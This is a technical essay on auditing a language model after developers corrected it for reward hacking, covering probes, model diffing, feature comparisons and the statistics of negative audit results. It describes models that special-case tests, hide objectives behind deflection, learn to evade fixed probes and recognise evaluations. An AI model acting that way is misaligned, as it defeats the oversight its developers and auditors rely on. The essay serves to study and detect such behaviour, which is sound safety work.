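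Wu and Tang extracted directions for taking shortcuts, deception and awareness of evaluation separately from the original model, a model trained without access to the tests, and a model that had learned to rewrite the tests. The directions from the two trained models were almost the same as the original ones, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (an angle of about 8° or less). However, the strength with which the models' activations pointed along the shortcut direction did change. It rose with the rate of cheating in the model that could rewrite its tests and stayed flat in the other trained model. A stable direction is therefore not a sign that the disposition is still there, since the original model had the same direction.

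Other results are less reassuring. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested whether a probe could still read which item the prompt had paired with a given name as a model went through reinforcement learning on code. The fixed probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted to the later checkpoint reached 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the loss, so the change was a mixture of the cases in the second and third rows of the table of AUCs. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model still in training fell almost to chance within 1,500 further steps, and correcting for rotation reversed only about half of the drift.

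Token position also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that probes for who wrote a text transferred between base and fully trained models with little loss when they read activations from the text itself. At the last position, even probes trained on the fully trained model did worse than those trained on the base model, in four of six model families on at least one set of texts. An auditor should therefore compare the models both where they read the tests and where they are about to act.

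None of these probes was applied to a model that developers had corrected for reward hacking. The results were most stable for properties that the later training did not particularly target, whereas a correction targets exploitation itself. Tsatsos cites work by Nguyen and colleagues in which the way a model computed refusals depended on the method of safety training. This gives reason to expect that correcting a reward hacker would change its internals more than later training changed the models in his own experiments.

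### Reading the difference between two models

Probes need the auditor to know what to look for. Model diffing instead compares two versions of a model to find out what training changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues used one of the simplest versions. They ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary text through a model before and after fine-tuning, and recorded the middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens. For token position j, they computed

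δ_j = average of (h_after,j − h_before,j).

Both models process the same text, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's largely cancels out the text's subject. The difference is what the fine-tuning adds to the activations regardless of the input.

The researchers interpreted δ in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that makes a model repeat a token and looked at which words the model then predicted. They also steered the fine-tuned model with δ while it answered unrelated requests. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. For this model, the first method produced words such as "cat" and "kitty". Under the second, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with an answer about "a cozy cat coffee".

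They then gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning in 33 test models. The agent could send up to five prompts to both versions of a model, and it identified the broad purpose for 91% of the models. An agent without the activation differences identified it for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. The relative gap was larger for details, where the first agent earned one of the top two grades for 30% of the models and the second did so for 1%.

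Comparing the exploiting checkpoint with the corrected one shows an auditor what the correction changed. An objective that the correction left unchanged is present in both models, so it cancels out in the comparison, along with the effects of the text both models read. To look for it, the auditor needs a third checkpoint from before the model learned to exploit its tests.

Let h₀, h₁ and h₂ be the average activations of the original, exploiting and corrected checkpoints on the same inputs. The share of the original change that remains after correction is

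ρ = (h₂ − h₀)·(h₁ − h₀) / ‖h₁ − h₀‖².

Suppose that, in two dimensions, learning to exploit moves the average from (0, 0) to (4, 0). If the correction then moves it to (1, 2), ρ is 0.25, because the correction has reversed three quarters of the original change while also moving the average in a perpendicular direction. If the correction instead moves it to (4, 2), ρ is 1, because the correction has added the perpendicular movement without reversing any of the original change, which would fit suppression.

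The difference h₁ − h₀ also includes everything else the model learned at that stage, such as better programming, which nobody wants to reverse. A better reference is a model that went through the same training with the exploits blocked. Wu and Tang trained such models, but a developer may find this too expensive for a large model. The auditor should also compute ρ on graded tasks, because a drive that appears only when a grader is present may not show up on ordinary text. Even then, the auditor should test ρ on a model known to have kept the drive before relying on it.

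### Comparing weights, features and outputs

An auditor can also compare the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, splits each matrix of weight changes into components,

W_after − W_before = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where u and v are directions of length 1 and σ₁ is the largest of the strengths σ. The method keeps only the first component, adds it back to the original model and questions the result. The hope is that the first component contains the planted behaviour and the weaker ones contain the training that taught the model to hide it.

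The researchers tried this on the 56 models of AuditBench. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a post on the same method, reports that an agent allowed ten guesses, as in the original benchmark, found the behaviour in 85% to 98% of cases for models trained on documents. For models trained on example conversations, it succeeded in only 18% to 38% of cases, which is near or below the benchmark's baseline. The ICML paper also describes a method that needs only the models' outputs. It amplifies the words that the fine-tuned model favours more than a reference model does, and it performed about as well.

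The gap probably exists in part because the weight method relies on the stripped-down model describing its own behaviour, and the example conversations contain no such description. Reinforcement learning on exploitable tests would not provide such a description either. The post also reports a test of the method on a model trained to exploit 52 biases of reward models. The agent identified none of the biases with one component, but with three components it identified three biases and began to suspect that reward models were involved. The post calls this test preliminary, and the idea that the components separate a behaviour from its concealment remains unverified.

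To compare features, the auditor needs a dictionary that works for both models. If each checkpoint has its own sparse autoencoder, feature 500 in one doesn't correspond to feature 500 in the other. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) solves this by training a single autoencoder on activations from all the checkpoints together and then freezing it. A crosscoder, which *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) builds on, also learns one set of features but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. The relative lengths of the two directions show whether both models use the feature or mainly one does.

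Methods based on sparse autoencoders do not always beat simpler ones. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a method built on a language model did about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders, and usually found more abstract differences in behaviour. A comparison can also miss the difference that matters. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes agents that found differences between a test model and its original but missed the secret behaviour the test model was supposed to have. The researchers blame the test model for this.

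### Why broad training leaves fainter traces

An auditor could probably read less from a production model than Minder and colleagues read from their test models, which had trained on thousands of examples about one subject. A model can reduce its errors on such data by representing that subject on every input. When the researchers replaced the part of the activation along δ with its value from the original model, the fine-tuned models predicted their own training data less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better.

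Mixing in other data weakened the traces. When the researchers added general web text to 40,000 documents about a false fact, even one page for every ten documents reduced the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agents no longer reliably identified even the broad subject. Some of the models also learned the false fact less firmly, which may explain part of the reduction. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

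Reinforcement learning on thousands of different coding tasks is probably somewhere between these extremes. The tasks share a subject, but the drive to satisfy a grader may be only a small part of what the model learns from them. The correction could be much narrower, such as a few thousand tasks that penalize special-casing. Minder and colleagues found that late, narrow training stands out even against all of a model's chat training. Comparing the original and corrected models might therefore produce words about honest test results, which the auditor could mistake for evidence that the model's aims had changed.

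### Concealment that appears after exploitation

Comparing several checkpoints can show when a trait appeared. An independent researcher did this with an open copy of the model from the 2025 blind audit. The copy was made from Llama 3.3 70B, which was trained first on documents about the biases of reward models, then to exploit those biases, and finally to resist questioning about them. The researcher ran the same answers through each checkpoint and used the same sparse autoencoder throughout. The table shows how much more active four features were, on average, on answers that concealed the objective than on answers that confessed it.

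| Feature | After the documents | After learning to exploit | After learning to resist questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflecting with appreciation or praise | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| Deflecting with stock self-description | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| A feature that training had induced | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| A feature that changes direction | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The two deflection features separated the answers only after the last stage, so learning to exploit reward models was not enough to produce them. An auditor who searched the second checkpoint for deflection would have found none, even though the model was exploiting its graders. Conversely, if a correction includes training on how to answer questions about reward hacking, new deflection features may come from that training rather than from a surviving drive.

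The evidence is modest. The researcher chose the features because they separated answers that conceal from answers that confess in the final model, which makes a strong result more likely there than at earlier stages. The researcher also ran the answers through the models without the questions that prompted them, and did not alter the features to test whether they cause concealment.

In a second experiment, the researcher told the model that a reward model, a peer reviewer or a member of the general public preferred some feature of an answer, such as bullet points or historical figures. Over 2,250 answers, the model complied 80.0%, 80.0% and 78.4% of the time, respectively, so it showed no special deference to reward models. The experiment could have missed a difference of less than about four percentage points, and the checks for compliance were crude. For instance, any answer with more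 than three line breaks counted as using bullet points.

The result fits a model that follows any preference it is told about. It does not rule out a drive to please graders because, unlike the contrastive method of Højmark and colleagues, the experiment never put the preferences in conflict. It also measured only behaviour, so the model may still represent reward models differently from other readers.

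### Corrections that cover only some contexts

A before-and-after comparison applies only to the contexts it includes. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, models that had learned to hack in Anthropic's production coding environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests, according to Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked in Anthropic's study: preventing the hacking, diverse safety training based on human feedback, and inoculation prompting, which changes the training instructions so that hacking no longer counts as disobedience. The success of diverse safety training is not evidence that a narrower correction, made only of chat conversations, would also work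 when the model acts as an agent.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models. The models learned to hack fairly consistently, but their wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave misaligned answers to 2.5% and 5.5% of two sets of questions, yet misbehaved 65% of the time in a test called Frame Colleague. Nobody had corrected this model, but if a correction had lowered the first two figures to zero and left the third unchanged, an auditor who only asked questions would have reported complete success.

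Other research suggests that chat and agentic tasks need separate checks. *ClawSafety* (2026) cites a study by Plaut in which safety training survived later training for helpfulness, but the trade-off between safety and helpfulness differed between chat and agentic tasks. If the old checkpoint cheated only in long agentic tasks, a comparison in chat has no positive control.

Written reasoning is a poor substitute for this comparison. When Golechha and colleagues penalised their models for drifting too far from the original model, some learned to hack while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. A correction could likewise change a model's explanations more than its behaviour.

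### Keeping the audit's detectors out of training

All of these comparisons assume that the correction did not train the model against the auditor's own detectors. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that models quickly learned to evade probes that stayed fixed during training, and kept the unwanted behaviour. When the researchers kept updating the probes, behaviour improved and a new probe could still detect the property. Training against probes therefore does not always ruin detection, but an auditor cannot assume that detection still works afterwards.

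Developers should not use the audit's detectors in the correction, either as a training signal or to choose which corrected checkpoint to keep. Before starting, the auditor should ask the developers which internal detectors they used and on what data, and keep at least one detector the developers have never seen.

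## Working out what a negative result establishes

An auditor may follow every step so far, using detectors the developers have never seen, and still find nothing. Three numbers determine how much this should lower the probability of a residual objective. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the corrected model still has the objective. The detection rate d is the share of models with the objective in which the audit finds it, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of models without it that the audit wrongly flags.

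### From a detection rate to a probability

Imagine 1,000 corrected models, of which 200 still have a drive to exploit their graders, so p is 20%. Suppose the audit finds the drive in 51.3% of those 200 and never accuses a clean model. On average, it will then clear 97.4 flawed models along with all 800 clean ones, and 97.4 out of 897.4 is 10.9%. In general,

P(objective | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

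The 51.3% figure is the success rate, averaged over all tools, that Sheshadri and colleagues report for their agent on the easiest type of model in AuditBench. On the hardest type, the average was 22.2%. At that rate, a negative audit lowers the probability only from 20% to 16.3%. The table gives the probability after a negative audit for other starting probabilities, with f = 0.

| Probability before the audit | d = 22.2% | d = 51.3% | d = 90% |
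|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 16.3% | 10.9% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 43.8% | 32.8% | 9.1% |

The conclusion depends as much on p, the probability before the audit that the drive remains, as on the quality of the audit. Auditors have little basis for choosing p, because no one has established how often corrections leave the drive in place. They can instead report how much the audit changes the odds and let readers supply their own p. A negative result multiplies the odds by (1 − d)/(1 − f), where d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. If p is 20%, the odds are 0.25. With d = 51.3% and f = 0, they fall to 0.12, which is again a probability of 10.9%. An audit with no false alarms would need a detection rate of 96% to lower the probability from 20% to 1%.

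False alarms weaken a negative result too. If an audit flags clean models as often as flawed ones, the factor is 1 and a negative result doesn't change the probability of a flaw. If it flags clean models more often, a negative result raises that probability. Something like this happened in the first phase of the sandbagging audit, when the auditors suspected all three clean models and the only model they cleared was a sandbagger. Readers therefore need both d and f to interpret a negative result.

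AuditBench's rates illustrate the formula but do not transfer to a production model. The benchmark has no clean models, so it cannot be used to estimate f. Its agent had to end every run with ten guesses, so it never reported finding nothing, and a miss means only that all ten were wrong.

The averages also include flaws that are easier to find than anything likely to remain in a corrected model. Flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion show in ordinary answers, and the agent reliably found them just by chatting. Behavioural tests would probably have caught such obvious flaws before the internal audit began. Suppose that 60% of residual objectives are obvious and 40% are subtle, and that the audit finds 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Then d is 52%. But if behavioural tests have already eliminated the obvious ones, d is only 10%, and a negative audit lowers a 20%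 probability of a residual objective to 18.4%.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the method used to train a test model also strongly affected how easily white-box techniques revealed a planted behaviour, even among models that showed the behaviour about equally strongly. The differences between training methods were not consistent across behaviours, techniques or model architectures, except that one method, which the researchers call integrated, often produced models that were harder to read. A detection rate measured on one set of test models is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another set, and probably a worse guide to the rate for a drive that grew during months of ordinary reinforcement learning.

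### Why repeating the audit may not help

Automated audits are easy to rerun, so an auditor may hope to make up for a low detection rate by repeating them. If each run has an independent 22.2% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that ten runs all miss it is 0.778^10, or about 8%. Ten misses would then lower an auditor's estimate that the model has the flaw from 20% to about 2%.

Repeated runs are less informative if the agent has the same average success rate but can never find the flaw in some models. Suppose it finds the flaw in 44.4% of runs on half of the flawed models, and never finds it in the other half. A single run succeeds on 22.2% of flawed models on average, as before, and one miss still leaves a 16.3% probability that the model is flawed. After ten misses the probability is about 11%, and it stays there however many more runs follow. Of the 1,000 models in the earlier example,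 900 would still pass, and 100 of those would be flawed.

One behaviour planted in AuditBench's models, Contextual Optimism, makes a model give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else. An auditing agent rarely identified it with chat alone, and none of the white-box tools helped. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave the agent a tool that gets the model to write the user's side of a conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. More runs with the white-box tools would probably have helped very little.

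Auditors can check whether repeating the procedure would help by running it many times on each of several test models and comparing its success rates across them. If it succeeds near 45% of the time on some models and near zero on others, repetition will help only with the first group.

A different method is more useful than a repeat if it misses different models. Suppose a model has a 20% probability of being flawed, and two methods each detect half of flawed models. One negative result lowers the probability to 11.1%. If the methods' failures are independent, both miss only a quarter of flawed models, and a second negative result lowers the probability to 5.9%. If they miss the same models, the second result adds nothing. Two probes trained on the same labelled episodes are likely to miss many of the same models. A probe and a behavioural test with an unfamiliar kind of task may have fewer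 misses in common, but the auditor has to check this on test models.

### What positive controls can prove

To estimate d, auditors run the procedure on positive controls, which are models known to have the flaw. Suppose the audit finds the flaw in all n of n independent controls. By the same reasoning as for Gao's alarm thresholds, the highest miss rate m that would still give such a perfect record at least 5% of the time is

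m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an audit detects the drive in all 14 controls, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the audit's miss rate is at most 19%. At a miss rate of 19%, a negative audit lowers the probability that the drive remains from 20% to 4.6%. Lowering the upper limit to 5% takes 59 controls without a miss.

By this standard, the blind audits so far establish little about detection rates. The researcher in the study by Treutlein and colleagues identified all three saboteurs, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%. Three of four human teams found the hidden objective in the 2025 audit, which is compatible with a success rate as low as 25%. All four teams examined the same model, so even that range applies only to how other teams might do on that model.

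The checkpoint from before the correction is probably the control most like the model under audit. Auditors can use its exploitative episodes to measure how reliably a detector works on that checkpoint. But it is only one flawed model, and a single detection is consistent with a miss rate of up to 95% across such models. Fourteen checkpoints from the same training run would be little better, because they share most of what they learned.

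The limit also applies only to flaws like those in the controls. If all 14 control models hardcode expected test values, detecting all of them is no evidence that the audit would detect a model that tailors its summaries to a language-model grader. Adding more hardcoding models would improve the precision of the estimate only for hardcoding. An auditor should therefore report detections separately for each kind of exploit, even though the numbers for each will be small.

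### Four claims of rising strength

"The audit found no residual objective" could mean several things, and readers may assume the strongest. An auditor should choose one of the following claims and present the evidence required to support it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No signal on these inputs | Tools and thresholds fixed in advance, with a full record of inputs, alarms and follow-up | The inputs lacked the trigger, or the tool does not work on this model |
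| No representation this tool can read | Proof that the tool works on the corrected model, and inputs that should bring the representation out | A different tool could read it |
| No influence on behaviour | Changes to the representation and to the grader's apparent preferences, with controls and enough trials | The influence appears only in other contexts |
| No such objective | An account of the model complete enough to predict its choices in situations nobody has tried | Present tools cannot provide such an account |

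An auditor can claim there was no signal without knowing how the model works. If a probe raised four alarms in 600 coding episodes and reviewers found honest code in all four, the auditor can report that, but a broken probe could have produced the same record.

To claim that the model has no representation the tool can read, the auditor has to show that the tool would have responded to one. Testing old and new probes on both checkpoints provides part of this evidence, and episodes in which the corrected model is told to exploit its tests provide more. The auditor also has to specify which representation is missing, because a corrected model will almost certainly represent its grader on graded tasks and can probably recognise cheating in code it reads. The auditor might reasonably claim only that the model has no readable plan to special-case tests while it writes its own solutions.

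A claim of no influence on behaviour is stronger because it also covers representations the tool cannot read. Suppressing a direction in the activations tests only the representation the auditor has found. To test the others, the auditor has to vary what the model believes the grader wants, as Højmark and colleagues did, and check whether the model's choices change to match.

Finding no significant difference is not enough to show that a model's expectations about its grader have little influence on its answers. Suppose a model draws attention to its own compliance in 10 of 100 answers when it expects the grader to like this, and in 10 of 100 when it expects the grader to dislike it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 8 percentage points either way, so a substantial influence is still possible. With 2,000 answers in each condition and the same rates, the interval shrinks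 to about 2 points either way. The auditor should decide beforehand how large an influence would matter, and run enough trials to exclude it.

Samples cannot establish that a model has no drive to exploit its grader, because that claim covers every situation the model might meet. If reviewers find no exploits in 3,000 independent episodes, they can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%, but a rate just under that could still produce nearly 1,000 exploits over a million similar tasks. The limit also does not apply to tasks of a different kind, such as those with a cue that the sample lacked.

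An auditor who understood how the model chooses its actions could in principle work out what it might do in situations nobody had tested. Present tools are far from providing that understanding. Sparse autoencoders can lack the relevant feature, and natural-language descriptions leave out part of each activation. A disposition to exploit graders might also consist of many separate habits with no common representation, so even a correct list of the model's concepts might not reveal it.

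### Whether interpretability can support a claim of absence

Researchers disagree about whether better tools could close this gap. Those who defend interpretability, the study of how models work internally, point first to the weakness of behavioural tests. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that good test results cannot set an upper limit on a hidden property, because a model that hides the property during tests produces the same results as one that never had it. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that alignment concerns what a model optimises for, so it "cannot be fully established without interpretability". *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) likewise presents internal evidence as a way to fill a gap that behavioural methods leave.

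If these arguments are right, a claim that the drive is absent requires internal evidence, but that evidence may not be enough. Seth and Sankarapu say that interpretability is not yet mature enough to suffice on its own. Orgad and colleagues complain that much of the research uses simplified tasks and small models, and that many studies lack rigorous comparisons with other approaches.

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei, makes the most optimistic forecast. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" with a high probability of identifying a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie. Anthropic's stated goal is for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Meeting that goal would provide a high detection rate, not proof that a problem is absent. With a detection rate d of 90%, a negative scan would lower the probability of a remaining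 drive from 20% to 2.4%.

Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would put the share found at 3% or less. In June 2026, Anthropic's sparse autoencoders still could not measure grader awareness in a model where two other methods detected it.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he no longer expects current research to produce highly reliable ways of evaluating superintelligent systems, with or without interpretability. He agrees that internal processes are probably harder for a model to fake than behaviour. But he thinks the usual argument for interpretability applies a strict standard only to behavioural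 tests, even though the best interpretability tools also have inherent errors. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that the most ambitious version of interpretability Nanda once hoped for is "probably dead".

Nanda objects to claims of absence because researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis but cannot easily show that they have missed nothing. He asks how much of a model they would have to understand, and whether 99% or even 99.99% would be enough. A commenter on his essay replied that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, so any deceptive mechanism in the remaining 0.1% would do no harm. With a sparse autoencoder, for example, they could replace each activation with its reconstruction and discard the rest.

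Other participants doubt that this would work. One says that explanations so far account for at most about 20% to 50% of the tiny part of a model they address. Another points out that a reconstruction can carry unwanted information in the exact strengths of its features, or in features that do not quite mean what their labels suggest. Running only the reconstruction might therefore preserve the objective. The proposal at least shows that claiming the objective is absent would require an explanation complete enough to replace the model.

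Nanda still thinks auditors should use interpretability, because it can add a signal whose errors differ from those of other methods. In the two-method example, that difference in errors accounts for the gap between 5.9% and 11.1%. The essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* is more sceptical, arguing that people would probably achieve their goals better without interpretability, particularly when a model behaves well to hide its aims.

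AuditBench gives this view some support. The researchers trained its models to conceal their behaviours in their written answers but not in their activations, which should have given white-box tools an advantage. Black-box tools still achieved the highest success rates. But the comparison covers only one set of tools and planted flaws, and Sheshadri and colleagues say that further work on the tools would probably improve the auditing agent's performance. Some white-box tools were also very effective on particular models. With an activation oracle, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs, compared with one of 16 with chat alone. With each of two black-box tools, it found the bias in 15 of 16.

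Seth and Sankarapu respond to such doubts by proposing voluntary trials. The developer would supply a probe, a test of which components the behaviour depends on, and a comparison of the model before and after training. An independent verifier would try to reproduce all three. The verifier or another independent body would set minimum standards in advance, such as an AUC of 0.95 for the probe, and the verifier would publish the result even if the attempt failed.

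They think the strongest objection is that this would only replace one kind of overconfidence with another. A probe's results might be reproducible even if the probe has nothing to do with what makes the model safe. They reply that agreement between independent kinds of evidence is more convincing than any one of them. If the trials fail, they want regulators to ask developers for narrower claims.

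The reply depends on how independent the three kinds of evidence are. If the comparison from before and after training uses the same probe, any mistake in the probe's labels will affect both. A minimum AUC also doesn't guarantee detection, because a probe can rank episodes well and still miss every unsafe case at its threshold, as one of Gao's did. More fundamentally, the trials would accept only claims that the model reliably does something in a specified context, which the verifier can check on a held-out set. That rules out "The model has no residual objective", which no test set can decide, though "The model solves programming tasks with faulty tests without special-casing" could qualify.

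Another objection is that an audit should not be asked to establish that the drive is absent. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue that internal evidence is valuable but should not decide whether a system is deployed. Societies let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think, relying on examinations, outcome monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw permission. Konrad and colleagues want similar safeguards for each specific use of an AI system. They also cite a clinical study by Basu and colleagues, which found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well a model's internals revealed hazards and how well its output dealt with them. Knowing what a model represents may therefore not be enough to predict or correct what it does.

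Seth and Sankarapu answer a similar argument about aviation and medical devices. Engineers in those fields know the likely failures comparatively well, and physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which their products operate. Advanced AI does not yet have such limits. A drive to exploit graders is also especially hard to monitor, because the model may corrupt the measure that the monitors use. Konrad and colleagues accept that models that recognise tests can compromise evaluators, and recommend using several kinds of independent evaluator.

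None of these defenders shows that present tools can establish that a model lacks an objective, so the sceptics are right about current audits. It is still unclear whether future tools will do better. Seth and Sankarapu say it would count against their proposal if internal evidence were no better than well-designed behavioural tests at separating aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones. To test this, researchers would need to score audits on flaws that arose in ordinary training as well as on planted ones.

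### A form for reporting a negative audit

An auditor can still report a negative result without misleading readers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey, warns that incorrect or incomplete interpretations can create false confidence in a model's safety. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence does not support the inference from the result to the claim. A fragile claim may be true, but readers tend to give it more weight than the evidence justifies.

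The form below follows their advice to fix thresholds in advance and to publish failures. It also adapts a rule from Konrad and colleagues, whose reporting standard has six components. They would withhold permission to deploy if any required component were missing, however strong the others were. The weakest part of an audit should likewise limit its claim. For example, if repeated failures triggered the original exploit, an excellent probe cannot make up for inputs that never include them.

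The example is invented. Its final probability uses the detection and false-alarm rates from the blind test, and the range reflects the small number of test models. If the true detection rate were 61%, the lower 95% confidence bound for 12 detections out of 14, the final probability would be 9.2% instead of 3.6%.

| Entry | What the auditor states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One of the four claims, with the target and the contexts it covers | In Python tasks scored by test scripts, the model has no plan to special-case that these two probes can read |
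| Model | The known exploit, the correction and any detectors used in training | The earlier checkpoint special-cased on 40 of 100 tasks with a faulty test. Developers retrained it on 5,000 repaired tasks with a text classifier and no activation-based detectors |
| Inputs | Number and kind, and why they should bring the drive out | 600 episodes with up to eight attempts each. Half have a faulty test, because the original exploit followed repeated failures |
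| Procedure | Tools and thresholds, when the auditor fixed them, and later changes | One probe trained on each checkpoint. The auditor set thresholds on 299 clean episodes before the audit and made no later changes |
| Controls | Detections in the exploiting checkpoint, and in the corrected model under instruction | 36 of 40 exploits in the earlier checkpoint, and 44 of 50 when the corrected model had instructions to special-case |
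| Blind test | Detections and false alarms on other models | The audit found the flaw in 12 of 14 test models and wrongly accused 1 of 20 clean ones |
| Result | Every alarm and its follow-up | Four alarms, with up to six false ones expected. Reviewers found honest code in all four, and no special-casing in the 300 episodes with a faulty test |
| Influence | Steering and changes to the grader's preferences, with controls | The auditor did not test this and makes no claim about it |
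| Probability | p, d, f and the result, with a range | With p = 20%, d = 86% and f = 5%, 3.6% remains, or up to 9.2% with a lower d. This holds only if a remaining drive would resemble the flaws in the test models |
| Failures and checks | Methods that did not work, and what outsiders reproduced | A search of SAE features missed the earlier checkpoint's exploits, so the auditor dropped it. An outside team reproduced the probe scores |
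| Weakest point | The gap that most limits the claim | No task lasted longer than an hour, and none had a language-model grader |
| Expiry | Events that call for a new audit | Further training, a new kind of grader, or a confirmed exploit in use |
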